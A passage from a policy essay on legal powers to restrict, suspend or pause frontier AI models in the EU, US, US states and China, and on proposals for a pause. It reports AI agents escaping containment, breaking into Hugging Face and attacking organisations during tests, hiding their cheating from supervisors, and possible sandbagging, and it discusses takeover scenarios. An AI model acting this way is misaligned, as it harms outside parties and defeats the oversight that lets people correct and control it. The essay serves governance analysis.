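The reason for the suspension should determine what happens on the review date. If officials acted on a suspicion, the suspension should lapse unless they can support that suspicion with evidence, because otherwise an unproven concern could keep a model offline indefinitely. The seven days should start only when the developer has given the testers what they need, or it could withhold material until the suspension lapses. After a confirmed break-in, the suspension should stay in place until the developer shows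 that it has fixed the cause. The deadline then applies to the reviewers, who must either approve the restart or explain in writing what is still missing.

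## Who has the legal power to impose each level

A developer can put its own models at any level up to suspension without anyone's permission. A government needs a law that lets it act, and no government has one that clearly covers every level. The European Union has the most explicit powers, but they mainly concern models on its market. The US government has already forced two models offline, though its legal authority to do so is much less certain than the EU's.

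### The EU's rules for the largest models

According to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, the *EU AI Act* covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack.

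Article 90 lets a panel of independent experts alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk, or to one that belongs in the systemic-risk category but has not been placed there. This partly makes up for the weakness of training compute as a signal of risk, because the experts can respond to a model that was trained with little compute but turns out to be dangerous. An alert needs a majority of the panel's members, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes.

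Many leading developers use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. It names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance some other way and can expect more questions.

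The Code has each company define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The company also sets trigger points for extra tests, such as a given amount of training compute or a wider group of users. Under the Code, a company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault.

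The Code gives legal weight to frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but it sets no common limit because each company writes its own tiers.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to Christoph, the Commission's AI Office can escalate from demanding documents to evaluating the model to requiring changes.

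Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if documents are not enough to judge whether the company has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026), which sets procedural rules, lets evaluators ask for the weights, the source code and every level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of the evaluators' work, so the company can't learn which tests they ran. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, whereas a company that refuses the AI Office risks a fine.

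Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about it. This could mean closer monitoring, blocking a capability or capping use (levels 1 to 3). The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (levels 4 and 5). If the provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

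Article 93 requires every measure to be "necessary and appropriate", but it makes only the milder ones depend on an evaluation. Read literally, it lets the Commission withdraw a model that nobody has tested. That may be unavoidable in an emergency, but at other times it would mean skipping the evaluation, which is the step most likely to show that a filter would be enough.

The July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act, and the rules set no end date for such an order. A company might argue that procedural rules can't create a power missing from the Act, although the Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

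Article 93 calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores them can be fined. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the same maximum applies to withholding information. A company with €20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to €600 million. If withdrawing a model cost that company €100 million a week, it would lose the same amount in six weeks. The threat of a fine should be enough to make a company hand over documents, but it might not be enough to make it comply with a long suspension.

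### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has so far used only the mildest of these powers. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*) to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

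In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic about a model that had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the answers and preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January.

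Those investigations would test whether the Act covers what happens inside a laboratory. The Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so legal experts have questioned whether it applies. Stanciuc's report mentions the counterargument that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment. Article 55 gives this some support, because it covers risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. OpenAI could also argue that its break-in happened in July, before the Commission could fine anyone.

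Even if the Commission wins that argument, its power to stop a training run is doubtful. An order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only makes sense if the model is on the market. OpenAI halted some of its own training last summer, a step the Commission may not have had the power to order.

The Commission also needs to learn about incidents quickly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), little more than one for each company that received a request in August. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 by 2030.

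The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, left these powers intact. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which depend on how people use a system, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider built the underlying model.

### The executive order of June 2026

In the United States, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June created a voluntary process for testing new models. According to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the National Security Agency runs classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

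The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no date by which everyone else may use the model, so the government and the developer could agree to keep it at level 4 indefinitely. The order also doesn't specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days, or if officials and the developer disagree about the results. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, at some legal and financial risk. It also expresses doubt that the government has enough experts. The agency that protects infrastructure from cyberattacks, one of the three setting up the tests, has lost a third of its staff.

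Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a different power against Fable 5 and Mythos 5: its control over exports of sensitive technology. Export controls limit who may use a model (level 4), so a developer that could check its users' nationality might keep serving Americans under an identical order. Export controls are therefore a poor tool against a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it, because they might leave it available to American criminals.

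OpenAI then limited a release without being ordered to. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for the voluntary process in early August and did not publish it.

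### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. After the government forced Anthropic's models offline, OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as a condition of release.

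The administration calls the process voluntary, which is correct as a description of the order. The order rules out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers do not have to apply for anything, and the order contains no penalty for releasing a model without approval.

A penalty elsewhere in the law can have the same effect, though. Suppose delaying a launch would cost a company $50 million, and an order to withdraw the model would cost it $500 million. If the company thinks refusing a request carries more than a 10% chance of such an order, delay is cheaper. The government does not need to make an explicit threat, because the company already knows what happened to Anthropic.

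One export order and one request are weak evidence of a settled system, but the arrangement is in some ways worse for developers than licensing would be. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a deadline and appeal against a refusal, whereas a developer that receives an informal request has no formal decision to challenge.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one political party early access to a model but not the other, or holding back a model that competes with a company his family has invested in. The article concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons,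 and a federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

Just Security argues that cooperation between the government and the leading developers is a greater concern than conflict between them. The order directs officials to design the framework with AI developers and mentions no other group. Large companies could therefore help decide who counts as a trusted partner, while smaller competitors wait for access.

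### What American law would allow

A president could not simply make the voluntary process compulsory. Courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance, and the June order does not rely on any statute. Just Security expects that courts would immediately block a permit system with no statutory basis. Mark and Scher (2025) likewise conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law, though they think emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency.

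Such a law would also have to respect the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The closest case dates from the 1990s, when the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged an export control that required a licence to publish encryption software. A district court held that his software was a form of speech. An appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which instructs a machine and is not meant for people to read. The case never produced a binding precedent.

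By the same reasoning, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. Even if courts treated releasing a model as speech, they would probably accept a requirement for advance approval, provided the procedure was fair. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to defend in court than restrictions on models, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

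The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn a restriction. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

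Penalties under the senators' bill could reach $250,000 per violation per day. Anthropic was spending about $109 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a daily fine of $250,000 would add about 0.2% to that spending. A board that could impose such fines but not restrict models would have little influence over the largest developers.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same text but sets a 72-hour deadline for safety incidents. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million there, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California.

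Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

These duties concern disclosure, reporting and audits, and none of them lets a regulator restrict a model. A state can still hold a developer to the developer's own framework. If a developer has promised in its framework to withhold a model until certain safeguards are ready, releasing it early could break the law in California or New York.

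This also gives developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic's old commitment to pause would have been easier to enforce than its current one, which depends on what competitors are doing. A state could prevent this by setting minimum requirements for every framework.

President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding those laws would generally take an act of Congress.

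### China's emergency plan

China handles AI incidents through the system it uses for earthquakes and epidemics. Its Emergency Response Law has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines recommend continuous automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but they are only guidance. Zhang and colleagues find the measures for preventing a catastrophe underdeveloped.

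Under one proposal, regulators would cover the first two phases, prevention and monitoring, by requiring frontier safety policies, the proposal's term for frameworks like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. During prevention, a developer would state which dangerous abilities call for which safeguards. During monitoring, it would test for those abilities at set intervals. If an emergency happened anyway, the developer would restrict or suspend access to the model, including for its own staff. Afterwards, it would investigate without assigning blame and rehearse its response to similar incidents.

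The case for making these policies compulsory is that companies have often failed to keep voluntary promises. Three Chinese companies agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but Zhang and colleagues found that none had done so. Five of the 17 other signatories had not published one either.

China already legally requires a check before release. Since August 2023, providers of public AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. The same rules allow regulators to suspend a service after a serious violation. The assessment covers political values, discrimination, individual rights and reliability, but does little to detect a model that could help build a weapon. Still, adding tests for dangerous abilities to this assessment would be easier than creating a new licensing system.

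In early 2026, Chinese regulators also restricted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that anyone can download. They limited its use at state-owned companies and government agencies because of concerns about data security. There was no central service to shut down, so they regulated the users. This can protect these institutions from a faulty agent, but it does not stop a criminal who has a copy.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by mostly Chinese experts, recommends preparing for severe risks by setting capability thresholds before deployment. It also recommends keeping several responses available, including reducing a model's functionality, reverting to an earlier version and shutting the model down. The report does not represent any government's position. Of the 24 countries it examined, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements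 for limiting a model's permissions and controlling its deployment.

The table shows how far the powers described above reach.

| Level | European Union | US government | US states | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3. Monitoring, gating and caps | Yes, after an evaluation or through binding commitments | By agreement | Only what a developer's framework promises | Partly, through assessments focused on content |
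| 4. Restricted access | Yes, for models on the EU market | For foreign nationals through export controls, otherwise by agreement | Only what a developer's framework promises | Yes for public services, and for use by state bodies |
| 5. Suspension of a released model | Yes | Indirectly, through export controls | No | Yes, for public services that seriously break the rules |
| 5. Suspension of a training run | Doubtful | Perhaps, under emergency powers | No | No specific power |
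| 6. Complete pause | No | No specific power | No | No specific power |

All four have the least power over models that a company trains or uses internally, although that is where both OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. A new law should explicitly cover internal deployment and testing, so that officials can act before a dangerous model goes on sale.

### What a fair power would need

Restricting models fairly starts with publishing the criteria. Officials can publish what kinds of ability they test for, what result leads to each level, and how a developer can get a restriction lifted. They may have good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. The same criteria should apply to every developer with a comparable model. Anthropic could then have asked in June why GPT-5.5 faced no restriction, and officials would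 have had to answer.

To keep a measure proportionate, the official who orders it should record which milder levels would not work, and why. The record can be short. For Fable 5, the official would have had to explain why Anthropic could not send security questions to a weaker model instead. If an order omits this explanation, a court should assume that nobody considered the milder measure.

Each order should also state its reasons and its end date. When the EU requests access to a model, it must already state the legal basis and purpose of the request. But its July rules set no time limit for keeping a model off the market in an emergency. The Commission could fix this without new legislation by putting an expiry date in every such order.

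In the EU, the Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*. But a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model stays in use. If a developer won its case against a suspension after 12 weeks, it and its users would already have lost a combined $1.8 billion, at the invented cost of $150 million a week.

A law could require the government to go to court to keep an AI model suspended. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court held that a censor could hold back a film only briefly before seeking a judge's decision, and that the censor had to prove its case. Similarly, an official could suspend a model immediately for seven days but would need a judge's approval to continue. An order for monitoring or a narrow filter, which disrupt users much less, could stay in force unless the developer challenged it.

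The judge would need to see secret evidence, and the developer would need a chance to dispute it. In cases that could lead to a fine, the Commission's July rules let a company's outside lawyers and technical experts read confidential documents but not show them to the company. In a case like Fable's, such experts could repeat the jailbreak on weaker models and tell the judge what they found, without revealing the jailbreak to anyone who might misuse it.

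## When partial measures are not enough

Suspending one model or training run may not be enough if the danger lies in models not yet built, or if several developers share the same fault. A government may then have to consider a complete pause (level 6). Existing models can stay in service during a pause, but it still costs far more than a suspension. Whoever might order a pause should therefore state in advance what would start and end it.

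### The argument for a pause

Supporters of a pause disagree about details, but their case has four common premises:

- a dangerous ability may appear between one test and the next;
- a model can do harm during training or internal use, before anyone decides whether to release it;
- a capable model may hide what it can do;
- some harms cannot be undone.

The gap between tests matters more when progress speeds up. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. In the earlier example, ability doubled every 13 weeks, the response took up to 16 weeks, and the trigger was 43% of the danger level. If ability doubled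 every six and a half weeks, the trigger would have to fall to 18%. A developer that cut its response time from 16 weeks to four could raise the trigger to 65%, so partial measures can keep up as long as developers can keep shortening their response.

Partial measures work less well against abilities that nobody thought to test for. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) therefore proposes basing a pause on training compute, which would stop a large training run regardless of what the finished model could do. This is an advantage over testing, but it would also stop harmless models.

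AI models have already caused harm during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and one of Anthropic's models attacked three organisations during tests. But containment, monitoring and suspension all apply to development too. If several developers share a fault, a regulator can suspend the risky kind of work, such as hacking tests with any route to the internet, at all of them and let other training continue. A complete pause makes more sense if repairs keep failing. OpenAI strengthened its containment after July and still had to halt training again in September.

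Concealment is a more serious problem, because most triggers depend on tests and monitoring. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. People could at least read those messages afterwards. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch a company that trains its model to underperform, by retraining the model on research tasks and having AI systems review the company's work. If nobody trained the model to underperform, the review would find nothing, and only the retraining might help. A pause would keep developers from building a successor with more abilities to hide, though it would not expose those the current model is hiding.

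Few people dispute that some harms are permanent. Permanence raises the loss L in the cost-benefit rule, but the probability p has to come from the other three premises. Permanent harm also makes it hard to know when to act. The AI Futures Project expects that an AI takeover would involve many steps. Unmistakable signs, such as a billion deaths, might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An earlier sign would be that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, but people may not agree on when that has happened.

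### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

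Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

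A further ban in the bill covers any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic" from a list of six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

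Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, points out that the sponsors say today's models can automate research and hack into computers. If so, the bill would outlaw models already in use, because it forbids companies from possessing or internally deploying a system with any of these traits. This goes beyond a pause, and the ban would continue after the department opened. The department would supervise developers as they removed dangerous abilities, which might let some models return. But a developer would struggle to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without also making it poor at programming. The traits would work better as triggers for lower levels of response, such as restricted access for a model that can hack.

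*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI.

### Other positions

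Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, want a treaty to halt dangerous advances in AI capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping current, safe applications available and maintaining the halt until development can proceed without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or catastrophic misuse. Article II of a draft treaty, published on the website for a book by two MIRI researchers, presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would have to prove only what a developer did, which is much easier than proving what it intended.

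Signatories of Pacing the Frontier, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, want the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Signing the letter did not mean endorsing a pause now. The letter later had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026). OpenAI said in a statement that the world will need to pace AI if frontier development accelerates enough (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

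The AI Futures Project supports a short mandatory halt, imposed by raising the customer minimum to 100%, while the government prepares the caps described earlier. If catastrophic abilities still seem far off, the group would skip the halt and start with the caps. Its members disagree about whether aggressive limits should begin today.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects a permanent, unilateral ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), but accepts that a temporary pause may be needed, perhaps for years. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good* opposes any moratorium, arguing that new technology creates better-paid jobs over time and that China is not slowing down. President Trump also describes AI as a race, and said in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

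### Would a halt hand the lead to others?

A company that stops alone may lose customers to competitors, and a country may fall behind. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would join it, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Dario Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, though he has since called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

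The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese developers train on the answers of American models and use algorithms Americans discovered. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies Chinese progress would fall to between a third and two-thirds of its usual speed. A three-month American halt would therefore shorten the lead by one or two months, and a one-year halt would eliminate it.

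The one-year figure is a judgement, and China could catch up sooner if it depends less on American research than the group believes. The group also argues that American companies cannot yet keep out state-backed hackers, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. A pause could even lengthen the lead if companies used it to improve their security, though a government would have to require this.

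Open-weight models, which AISI estimates are four to seven months behind the frontier, raise a similar problem. If a pause exempted their developers, open-weight models could catch up with today's best closed models. They would probably reach that level without a pause too, but by then defenders would have better models. A pause longer than a few months should therefore cover open-weight developers.

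Defenders would lose future tools but could keep the ones they have. Under the AI Futures Project's halt, they might get more use from existing models, because companies could no longer spend computing power on training. The objection is much stronger against the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose list of precursor traits would also cover the hacking models that defenders use now.

### Checking a pause and getting out of it

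Within one country, auditors inside each company could confirm that the company had stopped training models, though the AI Futures Project admits that people would keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

An international halt is harder to check because governments can hide data centres from one another. Without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry of chips, export controls, and hardware that prevents computation above a set limit, but they concede that some of this technology is not ready. They cite 10²⁰ operations per second as one threshold for regulating large clusters. At full speed, a cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours, so monthly inspections could miss the entire run.

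Ending a pause is dangerous because computing power can accumulate while nobody uses it for training. If the supply triples every year, developers will have nine times as much after two years and could train models far beyond anything people have tested. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for international agreements, which could last for years or decades. A government could reduce the danger by allowing each generation of training runs to use at most three times as much computing power as the last, so developers would need two generations to use the full ninefold increase.

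*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes avoiding an abrupt stop by having each developer wait a minimum time between frontier releases. The wait would grow by about two weeks per release, up to a ceiling of perhaps 12 or 24 weeks. Anyone can check release dates, and the participants could speed up again if somebody cheated. But OpenAI already took 11 weeks to replace GPT-6 Astra, so a 12-week ceiling would barely affect it. The rule would also let companies train and use new models internally without delay, although both of 2026's known attacks on outsiders happened before the models involved were released.

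### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law makes it risky for AI developers to agree on a pause, even if each would accept one that the others joined, because it generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

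Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, explains that the case is based largely on what happened on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together, and Hassabis, Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The plaintiffs call this an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They also cite a July statement in which employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

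Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, since executives can all favour slowing down without promising one another anything. The lawsuit could still discourage them from discussing the dates and limits that a joint pause would need.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them. A law imposing the same limit on every developer would be safer for the companies, because obeying a law is not a private agreement. OpenAI's proposed shared thresholds would probably need either such a law or official permission for the talks.

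### Conditions for starting and ending a pause

The conditions below come from the proposals above. The Act's precursor traits would trigger a ban, but they are included because a government could also use them to start a pause.

| Condition | Who proposes it | Could anyone observe it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| **To start** | | |
| A training run reaches a set amount of computing power | Sanders and Casar, and Al Ramiah and colleagues | Yes, before the run, if inspectors know about the data centre |
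| A model has a precursor trait | Sanders and Casar | Too late to be an early warning, since existing models already have some |
| AI can fully automate coding | AI Futures Project | Partly, because the company will know before outsiders agree |
| AI development accelerates too much | OpenAI | Probably late, and OpenAI has not said how much is too much |
| **To end** | | |
| A new department has staff and rules | Sanders and Casar | Yes, but this is no evidence that new models are safe |
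| Development can proceed without catastrophic risk | Scher and colleagues | Not directly, so someone would have to define the evidence required |
| Caps and auditors are ready to replace the halt | AI Futures Project | Yes |
| China is about to take the lead | AI Futures Project | Partly, because China could keep its best models secret |

None of the conditions for starting a pause is both early and closely tied to danger. A government could use a computing limit to define which training runs a pause would cover, and evidence that partial measures are failing to decide when to start it. For example, it could halt all runs above the limit for 90 days if models at two developers escaped containment after outside assessors had approved repairs. The government would have to justify any renewal, and training would resume in steps, with a safety case for each.

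That rule would take effect only after several escapes, which is too late if the first one could cause a catastrophe. For models that might be that dangerous, the government should require an approved safety case before training begins. If no developer could make such a case, the requirement would amount to a complete pause until one could.
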